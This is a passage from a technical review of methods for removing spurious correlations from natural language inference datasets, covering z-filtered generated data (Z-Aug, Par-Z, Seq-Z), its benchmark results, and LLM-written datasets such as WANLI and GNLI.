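If both generators produced 5 million samples (the paper gives the number only for the second), retraining raised the final yield by about 70%. But the share passing the confidence filter fell from 63% to 41%. Either the retrained generator made more mistakes, or the RoBERTa model was less sure of correct pairs that lacked the usual clues. The dataset sizes alone are not enough to tell which.

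### Combining generated and original pairs

Wu and colleagues combined the generated pairs with the original dataset in three ways:

- **Z-Aug** keeps the whole original dataset as the seed and adds the generated pairs that pass z-filtering against it.
- **Par-Z** runs z-filtering on the original and the generated pairs separately and merges the results.
- **Seq-Z** runs z-filtering on the original pairs first, then uses what is left as the seed for filtering the generated ones.

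| | SNLI | Approximate share generated (SNLI) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,367 | 0% | 382,702 |
| Z-Aug | 1,142,475 | 52% | 744,326 |
| Par-Z | 933,085 | 86% | 740,811 |
| Seq-Z | 927,906 | 86% | 744,200 |

The size given for the original MNLI is probably a misprint, since other papers, including that of Magomere and colleagues, list 392,702 training pairs.

Z-Aug keeps all the human-written data, so it can only dilute the artefacts. All 2,368 contradictions with "nobody" stay, and bringing the word's z-statistic down to 17 would take nearly 3,000 additional pairs that contain it and have another label. The seed also determines which generated pairs are accepted. At the start, the hypothesis-only prediction is at the top of all three lists, so the filter accepts only pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Hard test subsets are selected in almost the same way,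 which matters when judging accuracy on them.

Par-Z and Seq-Z discard about 77% of SNLI's original pairs and rely mostly on machine-written text. In Par-Z, the two parts can also pass their separate filters while being skewed in the same direction. If a word has the same count and share in both parts, with a z-statistic of 17 in each, its z-statistic in the merged set is $17\sqrt{2} \approx 24$. Seq-Z avoids this because its second filter starts from the statistics of the first filter's output.

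The datasets are public, and each record has a field showing whether the pair is original or generated. The download page, jimmycode's *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets (GD-NLI)*, swaps the paper's sizes for Par-Z and Seq-Z, for both SNLI and MNLI. The paper is probably right, at least for SNLI, because 127,000 filtered originals and 808,000 filtered generated pairs add up to about 935,000, which is closer to the paper's figure for Par-Z than to the page's. Users can count the lines in each file to check that its name is right.

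### What a z-statistic of 17 leaves behind

Wu and colleagues compared the strongest features in SNLI with those in the Seq-Z version:

| Label | Strongest in SNLI | Strongest in Seq-Z |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Hypothesis-only prediction (422.1), overlap above 0.8 (123.3) | "theres" (17.5), fewer than five tokens (17.4) |
| Neutral | Hypothesis-only prediction (436.1), "for a" (63.6) | "championship" (15.3), "living room" (15.2) |
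| Contradiction | Hypothesis-only prediction (433.9), "sleeping" (92.9) | "nothing" (17.0), hypothesis-only prediction (16.9) |

The drop from over 400 to about 17 is large, but 17 is still far above the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues' corrected significance test gives for SNLI's vocabulary. Word pairs and the other features add more tests, but even a million tests would raise the threshold only to about 5.6. "Debiased" here therefore means less biased on the listed features.

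The remaining values are close together because the filter rejects any further example that pairs a label with one of its top 20 features. The z-statistic of such a feature therefore stops rising until other features overtake it. The filter sets no fixed limit on the z-statistics, so their common level can rise slowly as the dataset grows.

How much a z-statistic of 17 matters depends on how often the feature occurs. Solving the formula for the share of occurrences with the favoured label gives

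$$\hat p = \frac13 + z\sqrt{\frac{2}{9n}}.$$

| Occurrences | Share with the favoured label at z = 17 |
|---|---|
| 145 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 300,000 | 35% |

Common features now have almost no correlation with the labels. When the hypothesis-only classifier predicts contradiction, it is right about 35% of the time, down from roughly 81%, again assuming that it predicts contradiction for about a third of the pairs. By the same calculation, the null feature limits each label to at most 34.2% of the dataset.

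A rare phrase can still predict the label perfectly. "York yankees" has a z-statistic of 16.9 for contradiction in the Seq-Z data, the same as a phrase that occurred 143 times and always in contradictions would have. The paper does not give the actual count. Each such phrase affects few examples, but a dataset of 900,000 pairs can contain many of them.

Near-duplicates also take up some of the 20 places on each list. In SNLI, "sleeping" and "is sleeping" both rank among the top five for contradiction, and three versions of high overlap rank among the top five for entailment. A longer list would catch more features, but it would also reject more data.

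Correlations that are not on the list can survive or even grow. Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that balancing in general leaves correlations in combinations of features, and that applies here. The filter does not count pairs such as "dog" in the premise and "cat" in the hypothesis, or combinations of words that are not next to each other. The hypothesis-only classifier covers some combinations within the hypothesis, but only those that BERT-base could learn, and a stronger classifier might find others. Users can add their own features, but only for correlations they have already thought of.

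### Settings, cost and a cheaper variant

These are the main settings for repeating the procedure:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Generator training | Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 24, five epochs |
| Maximum length | 128 tokens |
| Samples from the retrained generator | 5 million for SNLI, 4 million for MNLI |
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 |
| Listed features per label | 20 |
| Time on one A100 GPU, for each dataset | About 24 hours to train the generator and 35 to draw the samples |

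Training a generator takes a modest amount of computation by 2026 standards, but it has to be repeated for every new dataset. *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this step by using an existing masked language model, which fills in blanks, to rewrite examples until the z-statistics of the chosen features fall below 20. If a word appears too often with a label, the method blanks it out and replaces the old example. If it appears too rarely, the method keeps the word and adds a rewritten copy. In the paper's example, the method replaces the contradiction "He is sleeping" and "Nobody sleeps" with "He is awake" and "He sleeps", which is still a contradiction but doesn't contain "nobody". For entailment, it rewrites "Everyone stays" and "Nobody leaves" as "Nobody stays" and "Nobody remains", and adds this pair as another entailment with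 "nobody".

This took about 30 hours for MNLI on a single RTX 3090, a smaller GPU, and enlarged the dataset from 391,120 to 594,220 pairs. The method has much the same weaknesses. A BERT model trained on the original data picks the best rewrite, and labels can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, "They were cleaning the pace all right" is labelled as entailing "They are pushing the car". Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the features come from prior knowledge, and that lowering a feature's z-statistic for one label can raise it for another.

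## What models trained on generated, debiased data gain

When BERT-base trains on a generated, debiased dataset instead of the original, it makes fewer mistakes on pairs where the usual shortcuts fail. In the 2022 experiments of Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.3 points on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI and by 8 to 13 points on HANS. Z-Aug, which keeps every original pair, achieved this without losing in-distribution accuracy. Par-Z and Seq-Z, which drop the originals that fail z-filtering, lowered accuracy on SNLI by more than two points. Stronger models gained less, and there is little evidence about text from other sources.

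### Results with BERT-base

Wu and colleagues changed only the training data, and trained BERT-base five times on each dataset with the standard loss. In the table below, the models in the two SNLI columns were trained on versions of SNLI, and those in the other columns on versions of MNLI. The "suite" is the average score on seven adversarial tests that Liu and colleagues assembled.

| Version | SNLI | SNLI hard subset | MNLI matched | MNLI matched, hard | MNLI mismatched, hard | HANS | Suite |
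|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.45 | 80.34 ± 0.46 | 84.11 | 75.88 | 75.75 | 54.36 ± 2.56 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |
| Z-Aug | 90.67 | 81.78 ± 0.53 | 85.12 | 78.60 | 78.51 | 62.57 ± 5.91 | 74.3 ± 1.3 |
| Par-Z | 88.11 | 82.81 ± 0.37 | 83.27 | 79.19 | 78.49 | 65.11 ± 5.62 | 75.2 ± 1.4 |
| Seq-Z | 88.08 | 82.82 ± 0.15 | 83.41 | 79.19 | 78.44 | 67.69 ± 3.53 | 75.4 ± 0.8 |

The MNLI test scores have no standard deviations because the leaderboard limits submissions, so Wu and colleagues submitted only the best model from each set of five runs, chosen on the development set. Z-Aug's gain is nearly the same when averaged over all five runs on the development set, where the score on the matched hard subset rises from 76.39 ± 0.64 to 78.95 ± 0.76.

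Seq-Z gained accuracy on SNLI's hard subset but lost it on the easy pairs. If easy pairs make up 67% of the test set, as in the original fastText split, accuracy on them fell from about 95.4% to 90.7%, and the model lost almost four correct answers on easy pairs for each one it gained on hard pairs. Debiasing should lower accuracy on easy pairs somewhat, but Z-Aug lowered it by only about 0.4 points while raising accuracy on hard pairs by 1.4, a much better tradeoff for data that resembles SNLI.

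Seq-Z's 13-point gain on HANS is over Wu and colleagues' low baseline. With ordinary MNLI training, BERT-base scored 63.3% in Guo and colleagues' experiments and 61.2% in *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), so Seq-Z's 67.7% is only 4.4 and 6.5 points above those baselines. However, *UNMASK* (2026), a study of automatic shortcut discovery, also has a low baseline, about 52.4%, and a variant of product of experts improved on it by 12.6 points, almost as much as Seq-Z's gain.

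Scores also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9, so a single model trained on Z-Aug could easily score 57% or 68%. Wu and colleagues do not report separate scores for HANS's entailed and non-entailed examples, so some of the gain may come from models predicting entailment less often, as it did with Tailor's edits and with weak-learner debiasing.

HANS is one of the suite's seven tests and accounts for almost half of Seq-Z's average gain:

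| Test, after training on MNLI | Original | Z-Aug | Seq-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 71.7 ± 0.9 |
| Hard subset based on word patterns | 73.7 ± 1.4 | 76.1 ± 1.2 | 77.8 ± 1.2 |
| HANS | 53.5 ± 2.3 | 61.8 ± 6.1 | 66.9 ± 3.7 |
| Pairs on which single-word features mislead | 64.8 ± 1.4 | 69.1 ± 1.3 | 71.1 ± 0.7 |
| Antonyms and other small word changes | 85.5 ± 0.9 | 86.9 ± 0.6 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
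| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 81.6 ± 1.4 | 83.1 ± 0.9 | 82.3 ± 0.9 |
| Stress tests | 69.2 ± 0.8 | 70.1 ± 0.5 | 69.3 ± 0.8 |

Most of these tests target shortcuts that z-filtering also targets. The hard subsets correspond to its hypothesis-only prediction, and HANS corresponds to its overlap feature. The antonym pairs share nearly all their words, so the overlap feature probably helps there too. Surprisingly, Seq-Z gained only 0.1 points on the stress tests, even though they cover overlap, negation and length, which the filter also targets. A model may need to see sentences like "and true is true" in training before it can ignore them.

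### Quantity, label quality or less bias

The generated datasets are larger than the originals, a RoBERTa-large model has checked their labels, and their spurious correlations are weaker. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences on SNLI. In the table of their results below, "retrained generator" means the generator that learned to avoid the features z-filtering rejects. All generated pairs passed the RoBERTa-large confidence filter unless marked otherwise.

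| Training set | Pairs | SNLI | SNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.45 | 80.34 ± 0.46 |
| Z-filtered SNLI alone | 127,000 | 84.93 | 80.52 ± 1.03 |
| Retrained generator alone, no confidence filter | 549,000 | 75.43 | 76.05 ± 0.49 |
| Retrained generator alone | 549,000 | 88.59 | 80.41 ± 0.50 |
| Retrained generator alone, z-filtered | 549,000 | 88.12 | 80.67 ± 0.41 |
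| Seq-Z, cut to SNLI's size | 549,000 | 87.59 | 82.35 ± 0.46 |
| Seq-Z made with the first generator | 549,000 | 88.15 | 82.20 ± 0.23 |
| SNLI plus first generator | 1.14 million | 90.67 | 80.85 ± 0.27 |
| SNLI plus retrained generator | 1.14 million | 90.72 | 81.45 ± 0.52 |
| Z-Aug | 1.14 million | 90.67 | 81.78 ± 0.53 |
| SNLI plus first generator, all pairs | 3.72 million | 90.83 | 80.82 ± 0.27 |
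| SNLI plus retrained generator, all pairs | 2.58 million | 90.85 | 81.99 ± 0.47 |

The amount of training data explains little of the improvement. Adding about 593,000 pairs from the first generator raised accuracy on the hard subset by half a point, and adding all 3.17 million raised it no further. Training on Seq-Z still gave results two points better than training on SNLI when both datasets had the same number of pairs.

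The first generator's output did no harm either, although z-filtering would have rejected most of it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found something similar with a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MNLI, then trained it further on up to 73,000 unfiltered pairs generated by another Llama-2-7B trained on MNLI. Only one of the six starting models clearly showed the pattern they expected, with accuracy rising on MNLI and falling on HANS. Still, extra training on original MNLI pairs usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on the generated pairs.

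The generated pairs only slightly strengthened the shortcut. When every word of a hypothesis also appeared in the premise, the label was entailment about 92% of the time in the generated data and 90% in MNLI. When Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that complete overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap examples fell towards zero. Generated data can therefore severely reduce accuracy on these examples, but ordinary sampling did not make it biased enough to do so here.

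The effect of debiasing depends on how the original pairs are handled. When all of SNLI stayed in the training set, using the retrained generator instead of the first one raised accuracy from 80.85% to 81.45%. Z-filtering raised it to 81.78%, but this further gain is well within the variation between runs. Adding all of the retrained generator's output, without z-filtering, did at least as well on both the hard subset and the full test set. In this setting, z-filtering the generated pairs therefore had no measurable benefit beyond retraining the generator.

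Dropping the biased originals made a larger difference. Seq-Z reached 82.35% at SNLI's size and 82.20% when the pairs came from the first generator, so retraining the generator mainly saves computing time once z-filtering is in use. But training on only the 127,000 originals that pass z-filtering was no better than training on all of SNLI. Without a comparison to a random sample of the same size, it is unclear how much the filter compensated for losing 77% of the data. Training on the z-filtered generated pairs alone, at SNLI's size, also gave results near the baseline.

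Training on generated and original data together worked better than training on generated data alone. Models trained on all 808,000 z-filtered generated pairs scored 81.28 ± 0.57. Adding the 127,000 z-filtered human-written pairs from the original data, which produces Par-Z, raised the score to 82.81 ± 0.37. This gain is large for such a small addition, so the human-written pairs must contribute something the generated ones lack, perhaps more varied wording or more reliable labels.

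This comparison covers only SNLI and its hard subset. For HANS, Guo and colleagues compared their rewriting method with two standard ways of enlarging a dataset. Small random word edits lowered BERT's accuracy from 63.3% to 63.0%, and translating sentences into another language and back raised it to 64.7%. The targeted rewrites raised it to 69.0%, so simply adding examples again did not match the targeted method.

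### Learning from the filter

The confidence filter could help BERT-base for a reason unrelated to bias. It selects pairs whose labels match the predictions of RoBERTa-large, a more accurate model, and so passes on some of what RoBERTa-large has learned. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's predictions.

Filtering the generated data improves accuracy. A model trained on 549,000 unfiltered pairs from the retrained generator scored 76.05% on the hard subset and 75.43% on all of SNLI, while training on the same number of filtered pairs gave 80.41% and 88.59%. The model trained without the filter was less accurate on both easy and hard pairs, so its lack of an advantage on easy pairs is not a sign of perfect debiasing.

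However, 80.41% is about what BERT scores when trained on ordinary SNLI, so RoBERTa's labels alone did not produce a gain. They also produced little gain when Wu and colleagues added 3.17 million filtered pairs to SNLI. RoBERTa-large itself gained 1.5 points on the hard subset from training on Seq-Z, which was filtered by a model with the same architecture.

A model can also gain a little from a teacher no larger than itself. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, trained a BERT on SNLI and then had it imitate another BERT's predictions, which raised its accuracy on MNLI by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Accuracy rose by roughly another 0.4 points when the student also imitated the teacher on about 48,000 unlabelled pairs that GPT-3 had written to resemble four of MNLI's genres. For a much smaller student, training on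 the generated pairs with GPT-3's intended labels lowered accuracy on matched MNLI from 54.2% to 45.6%, but training on them with the teacher's predictions raised it from 54.2% to 57.2%. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, generated text helped only when the labels came from a reliable source.

Guo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a stronger filter is unnecessary. Their filter is a BERT-base model trained on the original data, as is the baseline. Training on their rewritten MNLI raised BERT-base's test accuracy from 76.2% to 78.7% on the matched hard subset and from 75.7% to 78.3% on the mismatched one, close to Z-Aug's gains. Without the confidence filter, accuracy on HANS fell to 57.0%, below the 63.3% baseline. The experiment does not rule out that some knowledge comes from the large masked language model that fills in the blanks. Running Wu and colleagues' pipeline with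 a BERT-base filter would test more directly whether a stronger filter is needed.

### Debiased data and product of experts

Wu and colleagues also trained BERT-base with a product of experts, on both the original and the debiased data. "Debiased data" in this table means Seq-Z for SNLI and Z-Aug for the other three tests, the versions they chose for the combination:

| BERT-base trained with | SNLI hard subset | MNLI matched, hard | MNLI mismatched, hard | HANS |
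|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, original data | 80.34 | 75.88 | 75.75 | 54.36 |
| Product of experts, original data | 82.92 | 77.54 | 78.33 | 63.40 |
| Ordinary loss, debiased data | 82.82 | 78.60 | 78.51 | 62.57 |
| Product of experts, debiased data | 84.48 | 80.03 | 79.28 | 68.75 |

On SNLI, the product of experts matched Seq-Z on the hard subset and scored 90.25% on the full test set, against Seq-Z's 88.08%, without needing a generator. But on matched MNLI, Z-Aug outperformed the product of experts on both the hard subset and the full set.

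The combination's gain was between two thirds and 95% of the sum of the separate gains. This is easy to explain for Z-Aug, which still contains the biased original data for the bias-only model to counteract. The gain with Seq-Z is more puzzling. Its data should leave a hypothesis-only model almost nothing to learn, and a bias-only model that cannot predict the labels hardly changes the training of the main model. A hypothesis-only model trained on Seq-Z may learn new clues. Wu and colleagues report only that the old classifier's predictions no longer match the labels, not how well a newly trained one would do.

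The other possible explanation is favourable tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 42 combinations of two settings and reported the best result for each test set separately, with one run per result. The three MNLI-trained scores in each product-of-experts row therefore come from three different models. If all 42 combinations were equally good and results varied only by chance, with the baseline's standard deviations, the best would still score about 1 point above average on SNLI's hard subset and 5.6 points above average on HANS. The MNLI scores are less open to this problem because their test labels are hidden. Tuning on the test set is common in this literature. For example, *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) follows earlier work in choosing its models on HANS because there is no separate out-of-distribution development set.

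Guo and colleagues reran the combination of Z-Aug and a product of experts with five seeds and a different bias-only model for HANS, a BERT given the words in no particular order. Replacing MNLI with Z-Aug raised the product of experts' accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0% on HANS and from 78.2% to 79.8% on the matched hard subset. Both gains are smaller than in the original experiment. Training on Guo and colleagues' own rewritten data gave similar accuracies of 72.9% and 79.8%.

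Published scores for other objectives show how little separates the methods:

| BERT-base method, trained on MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|
| End-to-end self-debiasing | 71.2 ± 0.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 69.3 ± 0.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 ± 1.2 |
| Seq-Z | 67.7 ± 3.5 |
| Product of experts | 66.3 ± 0.6 |
| Z-Aug | 62.6 ± 5.9 |

End-to-end self-debiasing, a 2021 method in which the model identifies biased examples during training, has the highest score. Debiased focal loss reached 83.0% on SNLI's hard subset, slightly above Seq-Z, and 89.6% on the full test set. These comparisons mix different baselines and tuning procedures, so a gap of two or three points on HANS is weak evidence of which method is best.

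Guo and colleagues' table lists Z-Aug's HANS score as 67.69, but that is Seq-Z's score. Z-Aug scored 62.57, well below the 68.96 of Guo and colleagues' own method. However, their baseline was also nine points higher than Z-Aug's, and Z-Aug improved more over its baseline (8.2 points against 5.7).

### Stronger models gain less and lose more

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three stronger encoders, using Seq-Z for SNLI and Z-Aug for MNLI. The table gives the gains over the original data in percentage points, on the development sets for MNLI:

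| Test | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 2.48 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| MNLI matched, hard | 2.56 | 1.40 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| MNLI mismatched, hard | 2.54 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| HANS | 8.21 | 4.98 | 2.91 | 2.73 |
| Suite | 3.1 | 2.26 | 0.94 | 1.27 |

For RoBERTa-large, only the gains on SNLI's hard subset and the suite are large relative to the reported standard deviations. The other three could be due to chance. ALBERT-xxlarge was run only once, so its results have no standard deviation. Stronger models have less to gain because they already resist these shortcuts better. The same pattern appears without generated data, as the product-of-experts variant in *UNMASK* gained 12.6 points on HANS with BERT and 4.1 with RoBERTa.

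Larger models may also lose more in-distribution accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured this accuracy after training larger models on Wu and colleagues' datasets. They do not say which version of the datasets they used, but the BERT-base scores they quote are those of Seq-Z.

| Model | Data | SNLI | MNLI matched | HANS | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original | 91.74 | 86.65 | 65.28 | 76.66 |
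| | Debiased | 88.71 | 85.29 | 70.35 | 78.10 |
| RoBERTa-base | Original | 91.90 | 87.20 | 72.19 | 78.52 |
| | Debiased | 88.24 | 85.93 | 75.55 | 79.67 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original | 92.87 | 89.80 | 76.35 | 82.22 |
| | Debiased | 88.30 | 88.38 | 77.92 | 81.97 |

RoBERTa-large lost 4.6 points on SNLI, gained 1.6 on HANS and did no better on the suite. After training on the debiased SNLI, all three models scored between 88.2% and 88.7%, close to BERT-base's 88.1%, whereas the weakest and strongest differ by more than two points after ordinary training. The debiased data seem to limit how well a model can score. Label errors are one plausible reason, because a stronger model can learn a wrong label just as well as a right one. By 2023, Seq-Z was therefore already a poor choice for training the best available encoder, unless the user expected data that contradicts SNLI's shortcuts.

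### Beyond the listed shortcuts

Unlike z-filtering, Wang and colleagues' own method needs no list of features:

1. Train a model on just 2,000 examples, so that it learns mostly shortcuts, and use its confidence in the correct label to rate how biased each training example is.
2. Sort the examples into five groups by this rating and attach a marker for the group to each example.
3. Fine-tune GPT-2 large to write a pair for a given marker and label.
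4. Ask it for pairs from the less biased groups, discard those with doubtful labels, add the rest to the training data and repeat. There are five rounds.

BERT-base trained on the resulting data scored 71.7% on HANS, up from 61.2%, and 76.4% on the suite, slightly above Seq-Z. Accuracy on matched MNLI rose from 83.9% to 85.2%, and on SNLI it stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline. Without the markers, the same procedure reached only 63.1% on HANS, so most of the gain came from steering the generator towards less biased pairs. Always asking for the least biased group lowered the HANS score to 69.5%, because the generator repeated a few patterns, such as a premise that negates the hypothesis with "not".

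Generated text can also contain artefacts of its own, and Serrano and colleagues reweighted human-written examples partly to avoid that risk. In Magomere and colleagues' hypotheses about company reports, for example, Llama used "might" so often in neutral pairs that the word had a z-statistic of 56.8. Z-filtering reduced it to 25.8, which is still a strong association. Words typical of a particular generator would be hard to anticipate from a study of human annotators.

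Little is known about whether the debiased data help on ordinary NLI data from other sources. Wu and colleagues did not use the four transfer tests in Liu and colleagues' collection. Their closest test was SNLI's hard subset, on which models trained on MNLI gained 2.8 points with Z-Aug and 1.4 with Seq-Z.

Chen and colleagues later provided some independent evidence while testing DISCO. They trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI and on its Z-Aug version:

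| Test | SNLI | Z-Aug | 100,000 SNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, hard | 78.5 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| MNLI mismatched, hard | 78.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |
| QNLI | 64.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 72.5 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Stress tests | 72.4 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| HANS | 73.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 |

The gains on MNLI's hard subsets are encouraging because the text comes from new genres, though MNLI's workers followed much the same protocol as SNLI's. The 10.5-point gain on QNLI is less impressive than it looks. A model trained on only 100,000 SNLI pairs scored 73.4%, so the full-data baseline was unusually poor. The same applies to the gain on the swapped sentences. Accuracy on HANS fell by nearly five points, but this may not be a real effect of the data, since HANS results vary considerably between runs and the paper gives no standard deviations for these scores.

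Guo and colleagues tested transfer more widely, but only for their own rewritten MNLI. BERT-base gained an average of 1.2 points across seven other datasets. The largest gain was 4.0 points on RTE, while accuracy on SICK fell by 1.1 points. The reported gain of 1.4 points on WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles with 71 development examples, amounts to one more correct answer.

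## Using large language models to write the training data

Researchers had to train GPT-2 on all of SNLI or MNLI before it could write usable pairs. Larger language models can follow instructions or continue a pattern from a few examples, so researchers can ask them for pairs unlike those in the original dataset. Models trained on WANLI or GNLI, two datasets made this way, transfer better than models trained on MNLI. But when language models received the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers, the models' hypotheses revealed the label more often than the workers' did.

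### WANLI: new pairs modelled on ambiguous ones

To avoid the crowdworkers' writing routines, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had GPT-3 do the writing and left the judging to people:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on MNLI and use dataset cartography to find the most ambiguous quarter of the training pairs.
2. For each of these, find the four pairs with the same label that have the most similar internal representations in RoBERTa. They tend to share a kind of reasoning rather than a topic.
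3. Put all five pairs in a prompt and have GPT-3 write five new ones.
4. Discard copies and fragments, then keep the pairs on which RoBERTa wavers most, in equal numbers for each intended label.
5. Have two crowdworkers label each pair, with the option of revising or rejecting it.

One MNLI pair matches a 5% chance that a part is free of defects with a 95% chance that it has a defect. Given this and similar pairs as examples, GPT-3 wrote a premise in which 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% were occupied.

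Step 4 needs a new measure, because cartography applies only to labelled pairs that were in the training set. Liu and colleagues ran the versions of RoBERTa saved after each epoch $e$ on the new pair $x$, and took the largest standard deviation over the labels:

$$\sigma(x) = \max_y\ \text{sd}_e\big(p_e(y \mid x)\big).$$

Keeping the pairs with the highest values is nearly the opposite of Wu and colleagues' confidence filter. WANLI could keep doubtful pairs because people labeled them.

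The workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, of which 107,885 entered the dataset. They had revised only 3.5% of those. The low rate was partly deliberate, because workers who revised freely in pilot trials reintroduced the familiar artefacts. When two workers disagreed about a label, one of their answers was chosen at random. Some of these pairs are ambiguous, such as one whose label depends on whether a fall of "almost half" counts as a fall of half.

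The prompts were balanced, but the final labels are 37% entailment, 48% neutral and 15% contradiction. GPT-3 often failed to copy contradictions, probably because it was trained on mostly coherent text.

Liu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on several datasets and tested its accuracy on eight others:

| Test | Number of labels | MNLI | MNLI with Z-Aug | MNLI with WANLI | WANLI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
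| HANS | 2 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| QNLI | 2 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| WNLI | 2 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 67.3 |
| NQ-NLI (answers to questions) | 2 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| BIG-Bench entailment tasks | 2 | 64.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 85.2 |
| Expert-written diagnostic set | 3 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| ANLI | 3 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 41.1 |
| FEVER-NLI (fact-checking) | 3 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 70.1 |

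WANLI has about a quarter as many training pairs as MNLI, but training on it gave higher accuracy on all eight tests, by an average of 11 points. Z-Aug's average gain was one point. Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered accuracy on seven of the eight tests. This fits the earlier SNLI result, where dropping the biased original pairs helped more than z-filtering the added ones.

The average gain is 14.7 points on two-label tests and 5.0 points on three-label tests. Two-label tests merge neutral with contradiction, so WANLI's shortage of contradictions does not lower scores on them. Some of the 11-point gain on HANS may also come from the model predicting entailment less often.

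It is also unclear how much each step contributed to the gain. Human labels, ambiguous starting pairs and GPT-3's more varied wording could each explain part of it, and testing them separately would have meant paying for several more datasets.

### GNLI: 38 domains and no human labels

Hosseini and colleagues wanted NLI models to work on kinds of text that existing training sets lack, such as reviews, forum posts and contracts. They first gave Google's language model PaLM 2 18 sample texts from eight domains and had it generate more domain names and texts. Its output leaned towards a few kinds of forum, so they chose 38 domains by hand, including legal documents, recipes, song lyrics and children's stories. PaLM 2 then wrote premises for each domain in two lengths, averaging 21 and 60 words.

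A second model, the 540-billion-parameter FLAN-PaLM, wrote a hypothesis for each premise and then the label. The researchers adapted it to the task by prompt-tuning on MNLI, which adjusts only a few input vectors (here 100) and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model is therefore less likely to memorise MNLI's sentences. A much smaller T5 model, fine-tuned for the same task, often copied part of the premise to make an entailment or added a negation to make a contradiction.

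The finished dataset, GNLI, has 684,929 pairs, of which 35% are entailment, 31% contradiction and 34% neutral. To check the labels, three of the researchers annotated 500 pairs. At least two agreed on 490, and the generated label matched that majority 80.4% of the time. It matched 89.5% of the 344 unanimous labels, which implies that it matched about 59% of the 146 majority labels with one dissenter. In one disputed pair, the writer of the premise promises to post a video of a solution once a phone has finished resetting, and the hypothesis is "I've already solved the problem".

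The main test was TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with its source. The datasets cover summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. Each score below is the average chance, in percent, that a model ranks a consistent text above an inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50.

| Training data | Training pairs | T5-small | T5-large | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
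| MNLI | 392,000 | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 162,000 | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 102,000 | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 656,000 | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 671,000 | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

GNLI's advantage over MNLI falls from 8.58 points for T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, to 2.96 for T5-XXL, which has 11 billion. Training on 392,000 GNLI pairs worked about as well as training on the full set, so GNLI's larger size does not explain the gain. For T5-XXL, the three older datasets together worked practically as well as GNLI. One would expect this pattern if the T5 models were partly learning from FLAN-PaLM's labels, since a small model has more to gain from a very large teacher.

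The longer premises may also explain more of the gain than the 38 domains do. With T5-large, three of the five summary datasets account for about 69% of the total gain over MNLI, and summaries usually have long source texts. The reported comparisons do not separate the effect of length from that of domain. Data made for a specific task still gave better results on that task. T5-XXL scored 88.1 after training on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written news summaries labeled by FLAN-PaLM.

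On standard NLI tests, the best training data usually came from the same dataset as the test. These are T5-XXL's accuracies:

| Training data | Tested on MNLI | Tested on ANLI | Tested on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 92.1 | 55.4 | 65.9 |
| ANLI | 90.0 | 73.4 | 67.0 |
| WANLI | 84.6 | 60.0 | 86.5 |
| GNLI | 91.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 |

On ANLI, models trained on GNLI scored only 2.4 points higher than models trained on MNLI, and 15.5 points lower than models trained on ANLI's own training data. Despite its broad coverage, GNLI evidently did not supply the difficult inferences that ANLI's writers had looked for.

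### SNLI's instructions, given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens when a language model simply replaces the crowdworker, which neither WANLI nor GNLI shows. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B almost exactly the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, giving 133,629 pairs. They excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because too many of its labels were wrong.

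The researchers checked 300 labels per dataset by hand. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset, one that only counts words (naive Bayes) and one based on BERT. All figures are percentages:

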